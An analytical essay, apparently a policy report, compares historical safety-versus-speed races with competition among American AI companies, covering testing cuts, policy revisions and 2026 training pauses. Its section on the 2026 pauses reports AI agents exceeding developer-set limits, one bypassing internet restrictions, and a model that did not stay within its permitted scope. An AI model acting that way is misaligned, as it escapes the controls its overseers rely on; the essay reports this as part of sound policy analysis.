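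Sources disagree about whether K-19 had an emergency cooling system, its most important safeguard. Some told Ølgaard that the builders left it out because fitting one would have delayed the submarine. The environmental organisation Bellona (2003) also writes that K-19 had no built-in system. Another of Ølgaard's sources says it had one that did not work. If the first account is right, K-19 is the clearest case in any of these races of builders giving up a safety margin to save time. A system that was fitted but did not work would point to bad engineering or poor maintenance instead.

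### The races side by side

| Contest and type | Development time | Lead | Warnings | Deaths | Who could halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 and L-1011 (domestic) | About 3½ and 4 years | Almost 9 months | Cargo door failed on the ground in 1970 and in flight in 1972 | 346 near Paris | FAA, for both manufacturers |
| New drugs (mixed, close to domestic) | 10–15 years on average | Median of 2.7 years, 1998–2011 | Different for each drug | No common count | FDA, for all sales in the US |
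| Uber's self-driving cars (domestic) | Still testing at the time of the crash | None yet | Supervisors had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule | 1 pedestrian | Arizona, for all developers there |
| Apollo (interstate) | About 8 years to the landing | No Soviet crew ever landed | Research on oxygen fires; harsh review of the contractor | 3 astronauts | US government, for its own side |
| Soyuz (interstate) | More than 4 years to the first crewed flight | Part of the Moon race | Three failed tests | 1 cosmonaut and 1 man at the launch pad | Soviet government, for its own side |
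| K-19 (interstate) | 25 months from laying down to commissioning | Soviet equal of Polaris came only in 1970 | Excess pressure in a test; unexplained loss of pressure | At least 8 crew | Soviet government, for its own side |

The times do not all start from the same point. The K-19 figure leaves out the years of design before workers laid down the hull, while the drug figure starts at discovery.

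Far more people died in the domestic races, but a DC-10 carried hundreds of people and a space capsule carried three at most in these cases. Measured by flights, the races between states look more dangerous. Soyuz's pilot died on its first crewed flight, whereas the DC-10 lost about one aircraft in every 390,000 departures. That comparison is also unfair, because it sets a spacecraft's first crewed flight against an airliner's decades of service.

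The victims also differed in how far they had accepted the risk. Grissom, one of the three men who died in the Apollo fire, had said in an interview a few weeks earlier that "we're in a risky business", according to *Chariots for Apollo*, another history of the programme. Passengers on the DC-10 had bought tickets for what they thought was an ordinary flight, and the woman Uber's car hit had not agreed to any risk. The sailors on K-19 were under orders, although the specialists who welded the pipes understood the danger.

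Even test pilots cannot consent to a risk that neither they nor their employer has noticed. Grissom and his colleagues had accepted the risks of spaceflight, but they were sitting in an unfueled rocket, in a test that nobody had told them was dangerous. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said that "we overlooked the possibility of a spacecraft fire", according to Time's *Space Blind Spot*.

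A more useful comparison is how developers treated the warnings they had. Here the largest gap is between the Soviet projects and all the others, including NASA's. McDonnell Douglas sold a jet after a door had failed in one ground test, while the Soviet programme put a man into a spacecraft after all three earlier attempts had failed. With so few cases, the gap may be due to chance, or to the Soviet Union being behind in both contests. Still, four differences between governments and firms could help explain it.

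### Secrecy

The Soviet public could not put pressure on anyone over the 1961 accident on the submarine K-19 because it did not know about it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006) quotes the former Soviet president as saying that all information about the accident stayed secret until 1990. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reports that sailors had to swear secrecy and even decades later were expected to lie to doctors at routine check-ups.

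Secrecy also kept others from learning from accidents. *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants* (Reistad and Ølgaard, 2006) reviewed 110 incidents on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships. In six, a reactor lost its cooling and its fuel was damaged, and in five there was an uncontrolled chain reaction. In one of these, at a shipyard in 1965, workers lifted a reactor's lid too high with the control rods still attached, because nobody had marked the limit correctly. Ølgaard thinks full details of such accidents could greatly help nuclear safety research in general.

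But hiding accidents from the public doesn't explain why people inside the system were not warned. K-8 and K-19 belonged to the same fleet. K-19's captain hid the failed pressure test from his own superiors, and the workers who knew about the Soyuz containers kept silent to avoid incriminating themselves. In the domestic races, too, managers at Convair did not pass on their engineer's warning about the DC-10's door, and American Airlines never learned that Continental had found cracked pylons.

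The cases differ in how long the faults stayed secret. Companies and open governments can hide a fault long enough for people to die, but they have trouble hiding the deaths. The DC-10 memo came out in lawsuits after the Paris crash, and senators learned of the Phillips review within months of the fire.

This also makes the count of accidents unreliable. Ølgaard found 35 credible reports of accidents on Soviet nuclear ships and five on American ones, but he warns that American accidents may be missing because more information was available about the Soviet fleet by 1996. The Soviet Union's collapse had opened its files, while the US Navy still kept secrets.

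### A state that inspects its own work

A government that runs a project and also judges its safety has a reason to be lenient. Six of the eight members of the board that investigated the Apollo fire worked for NASA, and critics complained that the agency was investigating itself. The Soviet inquiry had the same weakness, but worse. Dmitry Ustinov, one of the leaders who had wanted the flight, headed it, and its members included Mishin, who had designed the ship.

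NASA's inquiry board found many deficiencies in design, manufacture and quality control at the agency and its contractor, which it set out in a report of some 3,300 pages. The Soviet commission explained how the parachute had jammed but never recorded the factory's mistake, if there was one. Tkachev, the parachutes' designer, lost his job in 1968, although by the unofficial account his organisation had done nothing wrong.

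One likely reason for the difference is that NASA's board faced outside scrutiny. A Senate committee was holding hearings on the same accident and could question the same witnesses, so it could easily have exposed a weak report. The Soviet commission reported to the leaders who had pressed for the launch.

The domestic races also had conflicts of interest. The FAA, which also had to promote aviation, spared McDonnell Douglas a public order to repair the DC-10's door. Uber inspected its own testing because Arizona did not. A domestic race therefore makes an independent inspector possible but doesn't guarantee one. The FAA loses nothing if one American manufacturer beats another, whereas a Soviet inspector who grounded Soyuz would have been helping the United States.

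### Lawsuits and lost customers

Families sued McDonnell Douglas after the Paris crash, and airlines cancelled orders. The Soviet Navy had no customers, and K-19's sailors could not have sued over an accident that the state did not officially acknowledge. The navy replaced the damaged reactor compartment and put the submarine back into service. In 1972 a fire on board killed about two dozen more men, according to Cryptologic Almanac.

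The threat of losing money did not make McDonnell Douglas act in time, though, and the company opposed a public repair order even after the Windsor accident. NASA sold nothing to the public, yet it redesigned a spacecraft at great expense after the Apollo fire. The two responses are not quite comparable, because the fire killed three famous men and nobody died over Windsor.

Government projects can also remove commercial pressure from the firms that work for them. Brooke and Percy suspected that North American Aviation had performed poorly because, once it had the contract, it felt NASA had no alternative. They complained that NASA never made clear that the company would lose future business if its work was bad. NASA had only one supplier of Apollo capsules, whereas McDonnell Douglas's customers could buy an L-1011 instead.

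So the lack of lawsuits and customers probably makes it easier to neglect safety, mainly when nobody else can impose a penalty. Congress could partly fill that role for NASA because it controlled the agency's budget and could embarrass its managers in public.

### The value put on winning

States may care more about winning than domestic competitors do. Stafford and colleagues, whose model links risk-taking to enmity, expect that Britain would not cut corners to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. States also have to consider that a rival might attack them, which no aircraft manufacturer has had to plan for. Soviet planners were so worried about an American attack on Almaz, a planned military space station, that its designers gave it a rapid-fire cannon.

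The Moon race fits this explanation poorly. Both governments badly wanted the prestige, but both stopped for a long time after people died, which suggests that neither thought coming second would be a catastrophe. The submarine contest had higher stakes because the missiles were part of each country's nuclear deterrent. After K-19's accident, the naval exercise continued, apparently without disruption.

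The US Navy was in the same contest, but as far as Ølgaard could establish, no Western nuclear vessel had lost its reactor cooling, which suggests that high stakes alone were not enough to cause reactor accidents. The Navy did lose the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board, probably because a pipe failed and let in seawater. That was a worse loss than K-19's, but the reactor does not seem to have caused it. As with the DC-10 and the L-1011, two developers under similar pressure built machines with different weaknesses.

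A firm's managers can also value winning enough to take large risks. Lockheed was fighting for survival when it built the L-1011, and its managers would have lost everything they had worked for if it had gone bankrupt. But a government facing a hostile state has a further reason to accept danger, because its citizens' lives might be at stake and not just a company's customers. The public also has that reason to forgive the government for taking the risk.

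These four explanations are hard to separate because all four applied in the Soviet cases. K-19 was secret, the navy inspected its own submarine, nobody could sue, and the missiles mattered to national defence. Apollo lacked that secrecy and had Congress watching, and its developers corrected themselves more thoroughly than those in any other interstate case. This suggests that outside scrutiny mattered more than whether the racers were states or firms, though a single favourable case can't prove it.

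### Whether the interstate races were faster

The interstate races were not clearly faster than the domestic ones in elapsed time. The DC-10 took less than half as long as Apollo, but it was a new version of a familiar machine, and nobody had ever landed on the Moon. We can't calculate how much time the Moon race saved because we have no similar project without a rival to compare it with.

Apollo was larger. Its estimated cost in 1967 would have bought about 1,450 wide-body jets at $16 million each. That much money can speed up work without dropping tests, as it did for the invented shipyard Northline. Governments could also pay for things that no customer would have ordered. A company without government backing had little reason to go to the Moon, so the rivalry probably affected whether Apollo happened more than how quickly its engineers worked.

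K-19 went from the start of construction to commissioning in 25 months, which looks fast, but its missiles could reach only 300 nautical miles. The Soviet Union had no submarine equal to the American Polaris boats until 1970, about a decade after those entered service. Putting a weaker submarine into service early gave the Soviet navy some experience and a limited threat, but it did not close the gap.

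Soyuz 1 shows that haste can make a project slower. The earlier test launches had come within two months of each other, so another one would probably have delayed Komarov's flight by about that long. Just finding the cause of the crash took almost two months. The disaster also halted both Soviet projects to send people to the Moon, leaving little hope of flying around it in 1967 or landing on it in 1968. Uber took a similar risk when it removed the second person from its test cars, and it then had to leave public roads for nine months.

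The Soviet government did not put all its effort behind one competitor either. Mishin's design bureau and Vladimir Chelomey's had been rivals since 1960. When Chelomey designed the Almaz station, the government assigned a branch of Mishin's organisation to build the craft that would carry crews to it. Chelomey had dropped that craft by 1967, and NASA's history suggests this was perhaps partly because he did not want to work with Mishin's bureau. The government had authority over both men and a powerful foreign rival to beat, but it could not make them cooperate.

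## American AI companies as domestic racers

Like the two Soviet design bureaus, American AI companies compete with each other while their government competes with another country. Since 2023 they have left a record of who overtook whom, which releases made them hurry, and when they were willing to stop. Nobody can observe what they would do if China dropped out of the race.

### The dispute over China

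People who think China forces the pace mostly argue from the danger of losing. Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Defense Secretary Hegseth, who considers moving too slowly a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems whose goals don't quite match their users' goals. In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch argue that even a short delay might matter, because if China drew level only briefly, its leaders might attack Taiwan before the advantage passed. They compare the competition to two hikers running from a bear, who each have to stay ahead of the other the whole time, rather than to a marathon, which ends when someone crosses the line.

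In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib agree that the stakes are high but draw the opposite conclusion. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run, but if both runners are at the starting line, they should call the race off. By this reasoning, the closer China is to the United States in AI, the stronger the case for cooperation. They propose a joint laboratory, with inspections like those in nuclear treaties so each country could check that the other wasn't still racing in secret.

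All of this concerns what the United States should do. A manager at OpenAI could agree with Prasad and Welch's argument and still be hurrying to compete with Google.

Transformer collects evidence that companies bring up China when they want something from the government. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm, paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on President Trump's AI plan mention China more than 30 times, including in requests for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

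Companies can believe an argument that is also useful to them, as Transformer acknowledges, so a better test of their sincerity is what they do when beating China would cost them money. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that American companies have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones. It estimates that the main safety bills would raise training costs by 1% or 2%, cutting that advantage to about 9.8 times, while selling advanced chips to China could cut it to about two times. Yet Nvidia lobbied to sell its chips there, and some of the loudest opponents of safety rules supported the sales. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls on chip exports, which is more consistent with wanting to beat China, although it has no chip sales to lose.

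China also seems to be pursuing a different goal. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI in factories, hospitals and schools rather than AGI. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI, and its government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI, and those that don't can still take customers from American companies.

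Karpf expects the American companies to compete hard with or without China, and so do Arbel and Tokson. Executives might sincerely fear China, exaggerate that fear to avoid regulation, and still set their launch dates by watching their American rivals.

### Who overtakes whom

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into one index of what AI models can do. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. From then through June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

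All 17 record-breaking models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The lead passed from one company to another 10 times, and in the other seven cases a company beat its own model. Two of the 10 changes happened on 5 February 2026, when Anthropic took the lead from OpenAI and OpenAI regained it with a higher-scoring model. If only OpenAI's model is counted for that day, the lead changed companies eight times.

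Epoch's figures for mid-2026 show how much closer the nearest American rival was than the nearest Chinese one.

| Company | Country | Highest-scoring model | Release in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 |
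| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.7 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively tied. Epoch counts even the smallest increase as a change of leader, so some of the 17 changes could be due to chance. One American model, Grok 4.3 Beta from Elon Musk's xAI, scored 148.9, below both Chinese models in the table.

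The median of seven weeks makes the leader's position look weaker than it was, because OpenAI often replaced its own model before another company could pass it. A more useful measure is how long a model stayed ahead of other companies' models. Google passed OpenAI's GPT-5 after a little over three months, while the first Chinese model to do so seems to have taken eight months. Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks, but six months after that model's release, no Chinese model had passed it.

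Other estimates of the Chinese delay are similar. In data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI later found that the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Many leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Google and OpenAI have released some too, so this figure doesn't measure the gap between the countries directly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking ability.

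These tests may miss part of the difference. Interconnects AI points out that the tests use simple, standard setups for coding tasks instead of the tools that companies train their models to use.

The difference between the American and Chinese gaps matters for safety because testing takes time. Suppose a company wants to test a new model for an extra month, and its nearest American rival is two months behind while the nearest Chinese one is six. The extra month uses up half the company's lead at home but only a sixth of its lead over China. Astral Codex Ten's estimate of 1% or 2% for the cost of safety rules is therefore reassuring about national competition, but less so about competition among the companies. Astral Codex Ten says that people working in AI laboratories include delay in that cost, but a short delay that adds little to a training budget can still make a company lose first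 place.

China would matter more if the American companies slowed down together. If they all stopped for three months while Chinese companies continued at the same speed, a six-month gap would shrink to three. But Chinese companies might also slow down, because they learn partly from American releases and would have less to copy if there were no new ones. Arbel and Tokson describe Anthropic's evidence that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own systems on the answers.

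Chinese competition may also affect prices more than it affects the top of the index. Chan reports that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service because they are fast and cheap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that two recent Chinese models can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. An American company that stopped improving its products for a year might therefore lose customers to free models. Without Chinese competition, it could pause for longer, but only if its American rivals paused too.

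### Whose releases the companies answered

Companies have hurried in response to both American and Chinese releases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch's index on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had declared a "code red" and told his staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Google's launch. OpenAI could not have built the model in that time, so Google's launch can at most have brought the release date forward.

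DeepSeek's R1 had a similar effect in January 2025. Altman wrote publicly that OpenAI would "pull up some releases" in response to its new competitor, and OpenAI released o3-mini within days. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. This is good evidence that a Chinese company can speed up American ones. It also suggests that American companies respond to whichever competitor has just surprised them, whatever its nationality, and most of the surprises have come from other American companies.

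American AI companies also compete with one another for researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, Mark Zuckerberg offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion to work for Meta. By comparison, the US agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling to China had about $50 million a year for that work, although these are different kinds of spending, and a government can care about a threat without paying much to stop it.

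Executives usually mention competitors in their explanations without saying where those competitors are. Amodei was an exception in January 2026, when he argued, according to Semafor, that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe. When his company changed its safety policy a month later, it cited competitors in general.

### What happened to safety margins

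Press reports suggest that OpenAI has cut the time it spends on safety tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had squeezed tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. The Financial Times, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), reported that testers who used to have months now had days. OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and told the Financial Times that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

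A shorter test period could therefore mean that OpenAI ran its tests at the same time, as the invented shipyard Northline did, or that it skipped some, as Southline did. The press reports give the number of days, but to tell which happened, we would need to compare the tests planned with those completed, which the reports don't list.

One lawsuit makes a rarer kind of allegation, about motive. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat a Google event by one day, and that this left the company only a week for tests. This is one side's claim, but if internal documents confirm it, it would be better evidence of domestic rivalry cutting a safety margin than anything known about the DC-10 or Uber.

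Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the technical report, with the results of some safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google may have finished the tests before the release, but outsiders could not check them during those weeks, when people were already using the model. TechCrunch quoted experts who found that the report had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its public commitments.

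OpenAI is one of two companies whose safety policies take competitors' actions into account. In April 2025 it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

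Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with published safety plans, regular reports on risk and some outside review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic left that appendix in the policy through four more revisions up to July.

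In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presents the new policy as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent. Semafor describes the same change as dropping a pledge to pause. Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This resembles Armstrong's model, in which the leading team takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. Anthropic would rarely have had such a lead while the top model changed every few weeks.

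The policy's stated reason, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, is that if one careful developer stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Players in Polborn's model reason the same way.

Anthropic could have written the same sentence if only American companies built AI, because OpenAI and Google were closer competitors than any Chinese company was. The revision removed a promise that would have applied in an emergency, when keeping it would have hurt the company most. It doesn't prove that Anthropic skipped a test or released a more dangerous model.

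### The pauses of 2026

Six months after that revision, Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work anyway. Most of the pauses came after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond the limits their developers set.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for models the company was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

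In September, after another incident, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope.

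Meta also delayed a model in its Muse series. Zuckerberg attributed the delay to safety concerns but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

These decisions are the best evidence that a company can stop in the middle of a race. Like NASA after the Apollo fire, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped without any promise that their competitors would wait. They did so while facing rivals both at home and in China.

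The pauses also had limits. They followed failures that the companies could not ignore, whereas a safety margin is supposed to prevent failures. Two weeks is short even compared with an eight-week lead, though shelving a finished model is a much bigger sacrifice. Competitors also kept going. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's wider pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first. A company that stops alone still faces the disadvantage that Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge.

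Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, was an attempt to share that burden. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman agreed that the companies needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to do the same, while Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the Indian news agency ANI. The promise is useful because it would let outsiders see whether a company was cutting tests. But it doesn't bind anyone to a slower pace, and Amodei's wider proposal for coordination needs the other companies or the government to take part.

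### Which of the old brakes exist

No American agency has to approve an AI model before its developer releases it, so an AI company, unlike a drug company, can release its product sooner by shortening its tests.

Existing laws mainly require disclosure. According to Astral Codex Ten, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The blog estimates that such tests would cost a company about $25 million, compared with at least $25 billion to train a future flagship model. It reports that people in the industry put the true cost at about ten times as much, or 1% of the training cost, because of delay, staff and complexity.

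A disclosure law lets the public see when a company lowers its standards, but the company still sets those standards. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary policies became a foundation for these laws and for the European Union's AI Act. If one company weakens its policy because of a competitor, a law that relies on such policies may weaken too. An approval rule like the FDA's would avoid this problem by requiring every company to pass the same test.

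Compulsory audits, which Illinois' SB 315 provides for from 2028, come closer to slowing companies down. An auditor could compare a company's test plan with the tests it ran, which could answer the question that the reports about OpenAI leave open. The value of the audits will depend on what happens when a company fails one, since McDonnell Douglas sold the DC-10 even though it had failed a pressure test.

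Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported. The FAA's "gentleman's agreement" about the DC-10's cargo door was also voluntary and unenforceable, but it covered only one manufacturer. The accord has the advantage of including the main American competitors, so each has some assurance that the others have accepted the same terms.

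In AI, as elsewhere, liability works slowly and after the harm. The Raine case may force OpenAI to disclose how it chose a launch date, much as lawsuits exposed the DC-10 memo. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to prevent harm that a court could trace to its product, but much less reason to prevent harm that victims could not trace to one company, or harm too large for the company to pay for.

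Government also moves slowly compared with the technology. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in The Lord of the Rings who takes a day to say hello. The FAA had twenty months to act on the DC-10's floor before the Paris crash. At the average rate since February 2024, the leading AI model would change about 12 times in that period. A rule written for one model could be out of date before it took effect, which is a reason to regulate how companies test and when they must stop, rather than particular products.

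### Where the comparison with older races fails

A disaster in the older domestic races mostly hurt the company responsible and its customers, but a serious AI disaster could also harm every competitor and people who had never used the product. Careful companies can't protect the public from careless ones by making a better product. Chan warns that someone planning an attack could spread the work across several American and Chinese models so that no single company would notice.

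Companies or regulators could also withdraw the older products, as they did with the DC-10, Vioxx and Samsung's phones. A company can also switch off a model that runs on its own computers, provided the model is still under its control. But once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it. If its developer discovers a year later that it can help design a weapon, the copies will keep working. Repair after release, which worked for search engines, would protect only those who chose to install the new version.

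A lead may also be more decisive in AI than it was in airliners, because a DC-10 could not speed up the design of the next airliner. If AI systems become good enough to improve themselves, a company two months ahead might be six months ahead a year later, and second place would be worth much less. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last, because returns to computing power tend to diminish and electricity and hardware would still limit everyone. But even a mistaken belief that a short lead could become permanent would give managers a stronger reason to cut tests than Lockheed's managers had.

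The largest difference from the older domestic races is the government's interest in the result. The FAA had no stake in which American manufacturer won, but officials who believe the country is racing China have a reason to spare all the American companies from regulation. The first line of the White House's AI plan describes a race for "global dominance". Arbel and Tokson report that industry lobbyists used the race with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Senator Ted Cruz used it to argue against European-style rules.

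China may therefore mainly affect whether the US government restrains its AI companies. If China dropped out, the companies would probably still hurry to beat each other, but the government would lose its most popular reason for letting them. It might also lose interest in some useful precautions. Astral Codex Ten points out that rules protecting a model from Chinese spies also make it harder for a hostile AI system to escape, and that tracking chips to prevent smuggling could later help governments verify a pause.

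American talk of a race also affects safety precautions in China. When the White House published its AI plan in the summer of 2025, AI experts were meeting in Shanghai. According to Transformer, one Chinese participant told the researcher Samm Sacks that the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.
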